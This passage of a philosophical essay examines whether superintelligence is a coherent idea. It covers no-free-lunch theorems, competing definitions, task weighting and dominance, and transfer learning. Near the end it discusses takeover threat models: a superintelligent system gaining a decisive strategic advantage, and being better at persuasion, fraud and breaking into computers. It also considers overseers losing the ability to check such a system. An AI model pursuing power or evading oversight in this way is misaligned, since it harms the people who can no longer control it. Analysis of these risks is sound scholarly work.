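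Most of the definitions that fail do so on consistency. One requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and another, from Hassabis, requires the ability to do nearly any cognitive task that humans can do. Goldfeder and colleagues object that humans are not general, so a system that matches them would not be general either. They reject Chollet's 2019 definition, which measures how efficiently a system acquires skills, because Chollet calls human intelligence general only in a limited sense.

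Goldfeder and colleagues reject Legg and Hutter's definition, an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, as infeasible. The range includes every computable environment, and they think an agent with finite resources can't have strong ability across so many. They reject OpenAI's definition, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", because testing it would require an ever-growing list of benchmarks. Their list of definitions repeats this wording under another group's name, where they fault it for inconsistency. They note that some definitions fail for several reasons.

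The no-free-lunch theorem supports only the verdicts on feasibility, and only for definitions that claim to cover everything. The verdicts on consistency depend on the word "general". Replacing it with "broad" would remove the inconsistency without changing the systems the definitions describe. Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate this reply and argue that wording matters when it sets the goal of a whole field, because researchers who think of humans as general will aim too narrowly at imitating them. That may be good advice about research, but it has no bearing on whether a machine could greatly outperform people.

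Bostrom's definition of superintelligence is not among the seven, but we can apply the same tests to it. It passes the consistency test, because it claims generality only over "virtually all domains of interest". The theorem gives no reason to call it infeasible, because the definition does not cover every possible problem. It is weakest on assessability, since Bostrom leaves open which domains count and how large a margin "greatly exceeds" requires.

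Goldfeder and colleagues recommend a replacement, *superhuman adaptable intelligence*, which they define as intelligence that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks outside the human range. They would measure it by how fast a system learns new skills. The replacement has a similar weakness, because they leave "useful" undefined.

This goal is nearly as broad as Bostrom's, and on one reading broader, because it includes every human task where Bostrom says "virtually all". The main difference is that Bostrom's system already performs well, while theirs only needs to be able to learn to do so. They also doubt that any one model or architecture will be enough. But they could not consistently recommend surpassing humans across the board if they thought the idea was incoherent. So they disagree with believers in superintelligence about how to build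 it and whether it would be a single system.

### Averages over everything and claims about something

The claim that no mind is better than another "in general" follows from the theorem if "in general" means averaged over every mathematically possible problem with equal weights. It does not follow for smaller collections of problems. The two orders of searching the boxes were equally fast on average over all the arrangements, but searching from the right was much faster on the non-decreasing ones.

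Yudkowsky worked through a similar case about prediction in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2017. He compared two ways to predict the flips of a coin that may be biased. One always gives heads a probability of one half. The other, Laplace's rule of succession, starts at one half and, after M heads and N tails, gives heads a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2).

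Laplace's rule gives heads a probability of 1/2 on the first flip, 2/3 after one head and 3/4 after two, so it gives three heads in a row a probability of 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4. Three tails also get 1/4, and each of the six mixed sequences of three flips gets 1/12. The method that never adjusts gives every one of the eight sequences 1/8. Each method's probabilities add up to 1, so Laplace's rule can favour two of the sequences only by taking probability away from the other six, which is the no-free-lunch result for prediction.

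The gains and losses become very uneven in longer sequences. Suppose a coin lands heads 500 times in 1,000 flips. Laplace's rule gives that sequence about a twenty-fifth of the probability that the fixed method gives it. If the coin lands heads 730 times, Laplace's rule gives the sequence more than 10⁴⁶ times as much. The totals still balance, because sequences with about 500 heads far outnumber sequences with 730. But somebody who expects to meet even a few biased coins has good reason to use Laplace's rule.

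Yudkowsky orders several predictors by generality. A rule that always gives heads a 73 per cent chance is ideal for a coin with that bias and bad for most others. Laplace's rule does almost as well on that coin after a couple of hundred flips, and it can handle any other fixed bias. A person can also notice a repeating pattern such as heads, tails, tails, whereas Laplace's rule would only learn that a third of the flips are heads. Solomonoff induction, an uncomputable method that predicts with a weighted mixture of all programs, is the most general. Compared with the one before it, each predictor does well in a wider variety of the environments that the real world tends to produce. Yudkowsky calls the ordering informal, but it gives "more general" a clear meaning that is compatible with the theorem.

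The ordering assumes that the world contains regularities to find, and a sceptic could try to deny this. Arbital's *No-Free-Lunch theorems are often irrelevant* points out that one cannot dismiss every theorem of this type by saying that the real world is special. The second law of thermodynamics is also a no-free-lunch result, and it does rule out perpetual-motion machines in our universe. We therefore have to check whether each theorem's conditions hold here.

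To apply Wolpert and Macready's theorems, the sceptic would have to show that the problems we face are all equally likely, or at least that shuffling a problem's values never changes its probability. Hoel and Richards do not claim this, and neither does Chollet's 2019 paper. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, criticising Chollet's 2017 essay, described the theorem as the trivial statement that nobody can beat brute-force search on random instances of a problem, and thought it a bad sign that anyone would cite it to show a limit on AI.

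### Best at everything, or better than people

The argument also misdescribes what a superintelligence must be. The theorem rules out dominance over the set of all functions, but a superintelligence only has to outperform humans at nearly everything people care about, which is a much smaller set. It can do this without being best at every problem, just as most adults outperform a five-year-old at almost any intellectual task without being the best in the world at everything.

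Hoel's superorganism blurs this difference. It has to outcompete the best-adapted species in every environment, which corresponds to a machine that beats every specialist at its own speciality. The biological equivalent of Bostrom's definition would be a species that outcompetes one other species nearly everywhere that the other lives. For example, grey squirrels have replaced red squirrels across most of England and Wales, although greys could not survive at a deep-sea vent and reds remain in some conifer forests.

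LeCun's chess example has the same problem. It shows that machines can be far better than people at one task, which believers in superintelligence already accept. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) quotes Bostrom granting that bats interpret sonar better than people do.

Hoel could reply that even a modest rival must give up some ability to gain breadth, since every improvement at one task makes a system worse at another. A reader's comment on the essay answers this well. There may be a boundary at which every gain in one ability reduces another, but a system still far from it can improve at many things at once. A modern car is faster than a car from 1950 and also uses less fuel, although engineers at the limit of current technology must trade speed against fuel economy. The theorems don't show how far humans are from the boundary. The reader also pointed out that the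 speed of light limits every machine, but machines can still be very fast by human standards.

### Whether the argument proves too much

Arbital objects that the argument from no free lunch proves too much, meaning that the same reasoning would also establish something false. The human brain is a physical system, so any theorem that ruled out machine intelligence in general would rule out human intelligence too. Human intelligence works in the real world, so no such theorem can rule out a machine that works at least as well.

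This version of the objection supports only the possibility of human-level machines. In his reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky goes further and asks why the argument does not also rule out humans being much better than chimpanzees in practice. By the theorem, humans and chimpanzees perform equally well on average over all possible problems, yet only humans have walked on the Moon.

The sceptic can respond by accepting that the argument denies humans generality. Chollet, LeCun and the 2026 paper all say that humans are not general, so on their view this consequence is not absurd. Chollet supports the claim about humans by imagining a newborn human brain in the body of an octopus. He doubts that it would learn to use eight arms, or survive more than a few days, because the brain has built-in expectations about hands, a mouth and a moving head.

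Yudkowsky answers that built-in expectations can be either fixed or open to revision. The part of the brain that controls movement might resemble the rule that always gives heads a 73 per cent chance, and never learn. Or it might resemble Laplace's rule with a head start, as if it had already seen 72 heads and 26 tails. This rule also starts at 73 per cent, but if the coin lands heads 7 per cent of the time, its estimate would fall to about 13 per cent after a thousand flips and below 8 per cent after ten thousand. Both rules have an inductive bias, but only the second can overcome it. Which one the brain resembles is an empirical question. Yudkowsky adds that people at a set of controls would probably learn to steer an octopus-shaped robot, as they have learned to fly aeroplanes.

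The sceptic's response avoids the absurdity but gives up the conclusion about superintelligence. If "general" has the strong meaning that the theorem rules out, then humans are not general, yet they have built rockets and nuclear weapons. A superintelligence could also lack generality and still outmatch humans as humans outmatch chimpanzees. If "general" has a weaker meaning that humans satisfy, the theorem does not rule it out. The sceptic can reach the conclusion only by using the strong meaning when applying the theorem and the weak one when describing superintelligence.

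None of this shows that superintelligence is possible. The comparison with chimpanzees proves that minds can differ greatly in breadth and power, but humans might still be close to the top. In MIRI's reply, Yudkowsky argues that the limits of human performance are not the limits of performance, citing AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned Go in three days by playing against itself and surpassed everything people had learned about the game. The example shows this for Go, but extending the conclusion to scientific research or political judgement needs separate evidence, which the theorem neither provides nor rules out.

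### A charge of incoherence on other grounds

In their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) also call superintelligent AI "incoherent as usually conceptualized", but they make a different case. They explain it in the essay's second part without averaging over possible problems.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that intelligence is not well defined, especially as a comparison between species, and that nobody can measure it on a single scale. They therefore reject the common picture of intelligence as a line, with mice near one end, Einstein further along and a future AI far beyond him. They say power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, is what matters for the effects of AI. Humans gained most of their power from knowledge and tools, while their biology hardly changed. In that sense, modern people are already "superintelligent" compared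 with their ancestors.

They accept that AI capabilities will probably increase indefinitely, but they deny that AI is, in any useful sense, more intelligent than people working with its help. So their position allows for the very capable machines that Hoel thinks impossible, as long as people stay in control of them.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* answers the point about measurement with a 2017 parody by Garfinkel and colleagues, which "proves" that no machine could ever be larger than a human. Size has many dimensions, so it is hard to decide whether a snake 40 feet long and six inches wide is larger than a person, but everybody agrees that a jumbo jet is. Similarly, there may be no answer to whether Mozart was smarter than Einstein, but Mozart was certainly smarter than a tree shrew. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) makes the general point that things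 with many dimensions can still be ordered.

Dominance explains why the parody works. A jumbo jet is longer, wider, taller and heavier than a person, so it is larger whatever weight one gives to each dimension. Bostrom's definition compares a system with humans domain by domain, so it does not need a single scale of intelligence either. It does not depend on the line from mouse to Einstein, which is a bad picture of intelligence. The objection has some force when a machine is far ahead in some domains and behind in others, because whether it is more intelligent overall then depends on how the domains are weighted.

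*AI is Not Normal Technology* separately objects that the comparison with people who use AI makes the claim true by construction, since any improvement in the AI also counts as an improvement in the human team. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves accept that in chess a human partner can hardly do better than defer to the machine. They attribute this to speed, which they think matters in few other areas, and predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The 2026 critique considers these predictions already false or soon to be. Whichever side is right, these are testable predictions about what machines will do, and there would be nothing to test if superintelligence were incoherent.

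### The claim about resources

The theorems do rule out a machine that excels at literally everything, and Richards and Goldfeder and colleagues are right to say so.

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a system with finite energy that attempts infinitely many tasks has almost none for each, so a system that concentrates on a few tasks will outperform it. They present this as another way of framing the theorem, but it is a different argument because it depends on energy being scarce. Wolpert and Macready's theorem holds even for algorithms with unlimited time and energy, because it counts only the options they visit.

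It also assumes that each task needs its own share of resources. A child who learns long multiplication can then work out any of infinitely many products without learning each one separately. When tasks have less in common, learning many of them may take a lot of resources. Goldfeder and colleagues say that the AI that folds proteins should not be the AI that folds laundry. Whether a single system could do both as well as two specialists depends on how much the two jobs share and how much capacity the system has. Neither can be worked out from an average over all possible problems.

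## Defining superintelligence over the tasks the actual world contains

The usual answer to the no-free-lunch argument is to average over fewer problems. Pfister and Jud (2025) argue in *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* that intelligence is useful only in worlds with some regularity, since in a completely random world nothing an agent learned would help it decide what to do next. They therefore count only the problems that arise in regular worlds.

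This reply becomes a definition only when someone says which problems count, and how much.

### A score over a stated list

Write down a list of n tasks. Let pᵢ(a) be how well system a performs on task i, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let wᵢ be the weight of that task, where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1. The system's score is

S(a) = w₁p₁(a) + w₂p₂(a) + … + wₙpₙ(a)

Relative to that list and those weights, a system is superintelligent if its score is far above any human's.

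Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, writes the same quantity as the system's expected performance on a task drawn at random from the task distribution. Majumdar also fixes a budget of computing power, memory, time, examples and outside tools. Without a fixed budget, we might compare a system that had a year with a person who had an hour.

The no-free-lunch theorems cover the extreme case where the list of tasks contains every possible function, all weighted equally, so every system gets the same score.

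### Candidates for the list

The widest realistic range of tasks is Chollet's "universality", which covers every task that anything could tackle in our universe. He mentions it mainly to reject it as a goal. He considers the value of one range over another "entirely subjective", so researchers have to pick a range before aiming for a level of ability within it. He picks the human range. One of his examples of a task outside that range is finding the longest route through a small number of points on a map, which is possible in our universe but which hardly anybody needs done. People are very good at finding the shortest route, but they do worse at finding the longest than a crude rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point.

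Chollet sees no reason in principle why humans should be the most efficient learners possible. He says engineers may build systems that learn more efficiently than people over the human range of tasks, or that cover a wider range, and that such systems would have intelligence beyond that of humans. So although he once cited the no-free-lunch theorem against general intelligence, he accepts something close to superintelligence when the range of tasks is fixed.

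A list of the tasks humans can do has the advantage that every task has a human score. Majumdar objects that "human" is not a single standard, because people differ in schooling, culture and access to tools. This is a serious problem for defining *human-level* AI, but it matters much less for superintelligence, since we can compare the system with the best person at each task.

Some human tasks leave little room for improvement, however. A post on the forum site GreaterWrong distinguishes tasks that people already do almost perfectly, such as noughts and crosses, from tasks so hard that even a superintelligence could not be very good at them. Predicting chaotic systems is one of the hard tasks, because small uncertainties grow exponentially. Suppose the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days. Measuring today's weather a thousand times more precisely would then extend the forecast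 by only about 20 days, since a thousand is roughly ten doublings. No mind could "greatly exceed" a good meteorologist's range without far better measurements. Bostrom's "virtually all" therefore has to allow exceptions for such tasks as well as for noughts and crosses.

A shorter list includes only economically valuable work. OpenAI uses this list, and Goldfeder and colleagues trace the idea to the computer scientist Nils Nilsson, who wrote in 2005 about "the tasks for which humans get paid". Payrolls supply both the tasks and their weights, which no other list does. But the weights change over time. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues estimate in *From AGI to ASI* (2026) that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year, so a job that costs a billion dollars today would cost less than $1,000 in ten years. They expect the mental work that today's AI can do to become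 a commodity. If a task's weight follows its price, a machine that makes the task cheaper also reduces the credit it gets for doing that task well. Payrolls also leave out unpaid work, so childcare counts when a nanny does it but not when a parent does.

Goldfeder and colleagues' own goal also includes tasks outside the human domain "that have utility", a phrase meant to exclude an endless number of useless tasks. They acknowledge that they don't define utility. They mention economic value and agreement in society as candidates, and think the choice makes little difference to their argument. It could still matter to a claim of superiority, depending on the kind of claim.

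### Rankings that depend on the weights

Suppose three systems take tests in medical diagnosis, negotiation and translation. The last two columns give each system's score under two sets of weights, with the weights listed in the same order as the tasks.

| System | Diagnosis | Negotiation | Translation | Weights 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | Weights 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.40 |
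| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| C | 0.95 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.83 | 0.73 |

If we leave C aside for now, the choice is between A, which is excellent at diagnosis but very poor at negotiation, and B, which is passable at everything. A hospital might put most weight on diagnosis, get 0.54 + 0.04 + 0.10 = 0.68 for A and 0.36 + 0.12 + 0.10 = 0.58 for B, and choose A. An embassy that put most weight on negotiation would get 0.18 + 0.12 + 0.10 = 0.40 for A and 0.12 + 0.36 + 0.10 = 0.58 for B, and choose B. Each choice is correct for the weights used. A scores 0.3 higher than B on diagnosis and 0.4 lower on negotiation, so A comes out ahead whenever the weight on diagnosis is more than four-thirds of the weight on negotiation.

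The ranking also depends on the marking scale. With weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, B beats A by 0.59 to 0.58. If the examiners mark negotiation more harshly by squaring each score, A's 0.2 becomes 0.04, B's 0.6 becomes 0.36, and A wins by 0.516 to 0.494, although their negotiating has not changed.

C leads A by 0.05, 0.5 and 0.1 on the three tasks, and it leads B by 0.35, 0.1 and 0.1. The gap between two total scores is the weighted sum of these leads, which is positive whatever the weights, so the hospital and the embassy both choose C. C dominates A and B, meaning that it scores higher on every task. If a system trails on even one task, an evaluator who cares only about that task will prefer its rival. People can therefore agree on the better system without agreeing on the weights exactly when one system dominates the other. They don't have to agree on the marking scale either, because the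 higher mark stays higher under any scale that preserves order.

### Superintelligence as near-dominance

Good's description of an ultraintelligent machine amounts to a claim that it dominates every human. Bostrom weakens this claim with "virtually all" and strengthens it with "greatly". The word "greatly" brings back the question of scale. If the marks in diagnosis are the share of patients correctly diagnosed, C makes half as many mistakes as A, although their marks of 0.95 and 0.9 differ by only 0.05.

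*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) sets a numerical test of this sort for superintelligence, the top level of its scale. Evaluators sort tasks into families and compare the AI's average quality in each family with that of a group of human experts or the best automated rival. They divide the AI's lead by its standard error, a measure of how much of the lead could be due to chance. To qualify, the AI must reach a set ratio, such as 2, in every family and meet other conditions, including sustained self-improvement.

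The ratio shows how confident we can be that the AI is ahead, but not how far ahead it is. Suppose the AI leads by 0.01 on average in some family, and its lead varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 0.1. With 100 tasks, the standard error is 0.01 and the ratio is 1, so the AI fails. With 400 tasks, the standard error is 0.005 and the ratio is 2, so it passes with the same lead. A test of Bostrom's definition would also need a minimum lead.

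An AI could also lose on a tenth of the tasks in a family and still lead on the family's average. Bostrom's "domains" raise the same difficulty, since medicine includes diagnosis, surgery and breaking bad news to relatives. Anyone who says that a machine exceeds doctors at medicine must either weight these parts or claim a lead in each. A claim of dominance therefore becomes stronger as the domains are divided more finely.

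Most of the disagreement is then about which tasks to include rather than how to weight them. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that whoever claims to have built AGI also chooses the tasks, and can add or remove some afterwards. Adding a task can help or hurt a claim based on a weighted score, but it can never help a system pass a dominance test. A system that already loses on one task still fails, and a system that led on every task may now fail too. So a company has a reason to drop tasks and its critics have a reason to add them. Having the critics draw up the list before the test would meet most of the objection.

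The word "superintelligence" is useless if the list of tasks that defines it is short or badly chosen. AI Myths' *Superintelligence is coming soon* points out that even dogs might qualify if the only requirement is to exceed humans at a wide range of tasks. But a dog cannot read, so it fails any dominance test whose list includes the tasks people mostly care about.

If critics may add any task to the list, they can always defeat a claim of dominance, because no system dominates over the set of all functions. Requiring dominance on only "virtually all" tasks avoids this problem, but it makes the weights matter again. Suppose we add a fourth task, calming a frightened child, on which A scores 0.3 and C scores 0. C no longer dominates A. But C leads by at least 0.05 on each of the other three tasks, so it keeps the higher total as long as the new task has less than a seventh of the weight, however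 people divide the rest. They need to agree only that the exceptions matter little. This does not settle whether anyone could know in advance which tasks to list.

### Majumdar's theorems

Majumdar proves theorems about the dependence on weights. Under Majumdar's definition, a system is an AGI only relative to a task set, a task distribution, a performance measure and a budget, and it must meet nine conditions. One of these, breadth, requires the system to reach a pass mark on a randomly drawn task with at least a set probability. If that probability is 95 per cent, the system may fail up to 5 per cent of the time.

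Majumdar first proves that the same system can count as an AGI under one distribution and not under another. The proof takes a task on which the system does well and a task on which it does badly, puts all the weight on one and then on the other, and sets the pass mark between the two scores. With a pass mark of 0.55, A passes if every task is diagnosis and fails if every task is negotiation. The proof works for breadth, but does not obviously work for some of the other conditions, such as getting better at new tasks through practice on earlier ones, because a high score on one task does not show that the system can do this.

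The second theorem concerns the fragility of a system's status as an AGI. Suppose a system passes every task that currently has any weight, but the task set also contains one that it fails. Moving 6 per cent of the weight to that task is enough to break the breadth condition. The proof covers only shifts larger than the permitted failure rate, which is 5 per cent here, although Majumdar describes it as showing that arbitrarily small changes in the distribution can take away AGI status. For a system that already fails 4 per cent of the time, a shift of slightly more than 1 per cent would be enough.

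Another theorem says that the lowest score a system can get under any choice of weights equals its score on its worst task, which is 0.2 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.6 for C. A system therefore passes a fixed mark under every distribution if it passes that mark on its worst task, as C does for a mark of 0.6. Majumdar infers that no claim of general competence can rest on passing a fixed mark under every distribution. This is right for systems that do badly on some task, and in practice a long list will contain such a task for any given system.

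All these results measure one system against a fixed mark rather than comparing two systems, which matters for superintelligence. If the pass mark is 0.65, C passes under the hospital's weights and the embassy's weights but fails if all the weight goes to translation, so its pass is as fragile as Majumdar says. Its superiority to A and B is not fragile, because they score only 0.5 on translation. Similarly, a suitcase's weight depends on whether it is on Earth or the Moon, but a suitcase that is heavier than another on Earth is also heavier on the Moon.

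Majumdar concludes that claims about AGI are undefined unless they specify a distribution, and that predicting when AGI will arrive is a category error. That may be a fair criticism of people who use the term without defining it. But a claim that some machine will exceed every human on every task in a stated list needs no distribution, and it is reasonable to ask when it will come true. A claim about "virtually all" tasks is still fragile, because the ranking could reverse if the exceptions came to matter much more.

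Majumdar also poses a dilemma. No system can solve every problem, because some problems are uncomputable. If we restrict the problems to a set that some system can solve in full, the system counts as universal only because of the restriction, and "universal problem solver" just means competence in a bounded domain. This is a good reason to stop calling anything a universal problem solver. But a bounded domain can be enormous, and a claim about performance within one can be both achievable and meaningful, as "fastest over 100 metres" is.

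Majumdar's last main result is that no program can decide whether any given system is an AGI. It relies on Rice's theorem, which states that no program can settle any non-trivial question about the behaviour of arbitrary programs. The difficulty comes from programs that may run forever. On a finite list of tasks with a time limit, an examiner can run two systems, stop them when time is up and compare their scores. The theorem therefore does not rule out testing dominance over such a list, although it may rule it out over an endless one.

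### Strange intelligence

Two systems are hard to compare when neither dominates the other, as with A and B. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel argue that real AI systems are and will remain hard to compare for this reason. They say that for any model that divides the mental landscape into types of task, weights them and combines the results into a single intelligence score, such as 3.56, there will always be another model that is about as plausible and gives a very different score.

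Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human thinking "familiar intelligence" and AI "strange intelligence", because AI combines superhuman ability with errors that few people would make. Their main example is image classifiers, programs that label pictures. Researchers can make a classifier mislabel a photograph by changing it in ways the human eye cannot detect. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that this doesn't show the classifiers are stupid. They cite an experiment by Ilyas and colleagues suggesting that classifiers respond consistently to features people cannot see, and they compare the errors to optical illusions, which people don't count as evidence against human intelligence.

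If general intelligence means reaching a wide range of goals in a wide range of environments, one bizarre error matters little. Strict dominance, however, fails with a single loss on any listed task. It is debatable whether doctored photographs belong on the list. Almost nobody meets them by accident, but a criminal might use one to fool a security camera.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel think superintelligence is unlikely, not incoherent. They expect instead what the philosopher Susan Schneider calls savant systems, which far surpass humans in some areas and fall well short in others. They argue that because AI has a different architecture from the brain, people will probably keep some strengths that machines lack. This does not follow from the difference alone. C is best at diagnosis, while B is equally good at diagnosis and negotiation, yet C still outperforms B on every task. An architecture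 unlike ours gives us reason to expect uneven abilities, but depending on the machine, it could still surpass the best humans even at the tasks it does worst.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves accept that chess machines and self-driving cars are narrower than humans "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". Dominance supports, or nearly supports, this kind of judgement, since it holds under both Model X and Model Y.

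When neither side dominates, partial agreement about weights may be enough to pick a winner. People who disagree about how much diagnosis matters may all accept that it matters at least twice as much as negotiation. Then A beats B, because two is above the threshold of four-thirds. If they cannot agree even on that, it is sensible to report the three marks without announcing a winner.

In Pfister and Jud's own definition, an agent is more intelligent if it achieves more diverse goals in more diverse worlds, more efficiently and with less knowledge. They do not say how to trade these criteria off, so their definition also ranks one agent above another only when it is better on at least one criterion and no worse on any other.

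### A shift in meaning?

In the last section, the sceptic reached the conclusion only by using "general" in two senses. The sceptic can bring the same charge against believers in superintelligence. When someone objects that no system can be good at everything, believers reply that they only mean a system that greatly outperforms people at nearly all the tasks people care about. But when they describe the consequences, the sceptic can say, they have in mind a being that can do whatever it wants. If so, their alarming conclusions depend on this stronger sense, and not on the modest one that makes the idea coherent.

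The wording varies in places. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), a law paper on whether machines could become legal persons, first describes superintelligent machines as exceeding humans "across every domain" and a few lines later as exceeding them in "almost all meaningful fields of activity". *Superintelligence FAQ* defines a superintelligence as a mind much more intelligent than any human, without listing tasks. It then reports that Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had described superintelligent AI in interviews as "something approaching absolute power", but such power does not follow from its definition.

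The best reply is that the important conclusions need only a comparison with humans. Humans are not omnipotent, yet they keep chimpanzees in zoos. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein and colleagues, including Legg, say that a superintelligence would not be omnipotent, and that we cannot be certain it could cure ageing, rebuild matter with tiny robots or restore the climate to its pre-industrial state. A believer in superintelligence who holds this view uses the restricted sense of the term throughout.

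An argument that superintelligence is dangerous need not change the meaning of the word partway through. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, a forum essay by a critic of Bostrom, reconstructs his main argument in numbered premises. One is that superintelligence, as he defines it, will probably arrive within decades or centuries. The next is that some superintelligent agent would probably gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that no power on Earth could stop it from doing as it pleased. The step from superior performance to power is a separate premise, which readers can accept or reject. This version therefore does not equivocate, and the remaining question is how much the definition supports the second premise.

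Defining superintelligence over real-world tasks gives some support to the argument that a superintelligence could seize power. If the list of tasks includes military strategy, persuasion, fraud and breaking into computers, then a system that greatly outperforms people on the whole list is better than people at the skills one would use to seize power. If the exceptions allowed by "virtually all" include handling machinery or winning people's trust, the support is weaker, though the system still meets the definition. Anyone making the argument therefore has to name the tasks that matter for power and claim that the system would be superior at those.

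It also matters whom the system surpasses. Someone who lays bricks twice as fast as any colleague will still finish a wall later than ten colleagues working together. Similarly, a machine that outperforms each individual human on every task might not outperform a government or a large company. Partly for this reason, Genewein and colleagues describe superintelligence as more capable than large organisations of humans. A machine that met their definition would support the premise about power much more strongly than one that met only Bostrom's.

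Resources also matter. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel (2026) recalls defining intelligence as the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. His companion replied that this would make Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel conceded that he had in effect defined intelligence as power. Majumdar's budget removes this problem because it compares systems that have the same resources, so a dictator and a clerk would face the same task with the same money and staff. But a definition with a fixed budget does not predict who will have more resources, and a superintelligence with no money, no allies and one slow computer might achieve little.

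The definition of superintelligence also leaves open whether AI will improve itself ever faster. If AI research is on the list of tasks, a superintelligence would be better at it than human researchers, as Good argued. The speed of progress would then depend on how much each improvement yields. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more and better chips, has been growing about tenfold a year. If each equal step in ability needs ten times as much effective computing power as the last, that growth produces one step a year. If ability is instead proportional to effective computing power, it grows tenfold a year.

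*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) infers a loss of human control directly from the gap in ability. It uses the philosopher Philip Pettit's idea that one party dominates another politically if it has an uncontrolled capacity to interfere in the other's life, whether or not it does so. The paper argues that a superintelligent agent has this capacity simply because its abilities radically exceed those of its overseers, who can no longer monitor, contest and override its decisions. This inference assumes that people who cannot do a task cannot check it either. The assumption is false for a sudoku, which most adults can check faster than they can solve, but it is often true in chess, where a beginner may not see why a grandmaster's move was good until the game is nearly over. How much of a superintelligence's work would be easier to check than to do depends on the tasks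 people give it.

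## Whether limited resources favour specialists over one general system

Limited resources give a reason to doubt general systems that doesn't depend on averaging over every possible function. Any real system has limited memory, computing power and training data, and what it uses for one task it cannot use for another. Goldfeder and colleagues argue for specialists on the grounds that energy spread over many tasks leaves little for each, that tasks interfere when one network learns them all, that planning across arbitrary environments is intractable, and that the large models that look general get their best results from specialists inside them. Some of these claims follow from theorems, and the rest are predictions about what engineers will find.

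### Dividing a fixed budget

The claim about energy is mostly arithmetic, since adding tasks to a fixed budget shrinks each task's share, and we can prove something close to it. Among all the systems that anyone could build within a given budget, one folds proteins at least as well as any other. A generalist with the same budget can therefore at most tie with the best possible specialist at the specialist's own task. To conclude that the generalist does worse, the sceptic must add that its other tasks use up capacity that protein folding needed, which only experiment can show.

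The proof also assumes equal budgets. Superintelligence is defined by comparison with people, and a human brain runs on about 20 watts. A data centre that draws 20 megawatts could give that much power to each of a million tasks. This doesn't show that the machine would win, because a brain may get far more out of each watt. But each task's share shrinks to zero only if the list of tasks is infinite, and a list of the domains that interest people need not be. A generalist can also lose to the best specialist and still beat people, just as a good chess program on a phone beats the world champion but loses to the same program on a powerful server.

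### Tasks that share the cost of learning

If we divide the budget by the number of tasks, we assume that nothing learned for one task helps with another. Tripuraneni and Jordan (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, study the case where it does. Their tasks all share a stage h, which turns the raw input into useful features, and each task has its own stage f, which uses those features to produce an answer. For example, programs that sort scanned letters into invoices, complaints or job applications all have to recognise the characters on the page first.

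If C(H) measures how hard the shared stage is to learn and C(F) how hard each task's own stage is, the number of examples needed to learn t tasks together grows as C(H) + tC(F), and each further task needs only about C(F). Suppose the shared stage takes 10,000 examples and each task's own stage takes 100. Learning 50 tasks separately takes 50 × 10,100 = 505,000 examples, while learning them together takes 10,000 + 50 × 100 = 15,000, or 300 per task. A fifty-first task takes 100 more. *Learning Internal Representations* (2019), a doctoral thesis, puts the greatest possible saving from learning n tasks together at n-fold, which would be 50-fold here, and the saving in this example is about 34-fold.

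The theorem holds only if the tasks share a stage and are diverse enough to reveal all of it. Fifty tasks that depended only on the digits in a letter would not teach a system to read the words. In *The Benefit of Multitask Representation Learning*, Maurer, Pontil and Romera-Paredes (2015) show that, for a simple kind of classifier, whether joint learning beats separate learning depends on the number of tasks, the number of examples and how complicated the data are.

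*A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning* (Hanneke and Kpotufe, 2020) shows a limit on what a learner can gain by combining many datasets for one target task. Suppose a hospital wants a rule for diagnosing a disease and has records from a thousand other hospitals. The best rule is the same everywhere, but some records are much more informative than others, and the hospital doesn't know which. Unless the diagnoses contain very little noise, no method that uses the records alone can guarantee that its results improve as the number of hospitals grows. If someone ranks the hospitals by how relevant their records are to the target, a simple method comes close to the best possible result.

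The original proof worked only when each dataset was small. *When More Data Doesn't Help* (Hanneke and Xu, 2026) extends it to datasets of any size, although the number of datasets must grow exponentially with the size of each. So longer records from each hospital would not solve the problem.

These theorems show that learning from other tasks is not guaranteed to improve performance, but the sceptic needs a stronger result. A learner can always ignore the other hospitals and use only the target hospital's records, as a specialist would. Neither proof covers the case of a shared first stage. The theorems do show that a system needs some prior knowledge of how tasks are related to be sure of gaining from them, and this knowledge is another inductive bias.

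### Negative transfer

Sometimes learning one task makes a system worse at another, which researchers call *negative transfer*. *Multi-Task Learning for Metal Alloy Property Prediction* (2025) lists three causes: tasks that need different internal representations, tasks with very unequal amounts of data, and conflicting gradients, which means that the tasks push the network's adjustable numbers in conflicting directions during training.

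Suppose a model has only one adjustable number, w. One task needs w = 1, another needs w = 3, and the penalty is the square of the distance from the right value. If the model trains equally on both, it learns w = 2 and has a penalty of 1 on each task, while a specialist would have no penalty. If the first task has nine times as much data, the model learns w = 1.2, and the penalties are 0.04 on the first task and 3.24 on the second. With a second adjustable number and a way of telling the tasks apart, the model would have no penalty on either. The conflict arises because the two tasks share a number, so extra capacity can remove it.

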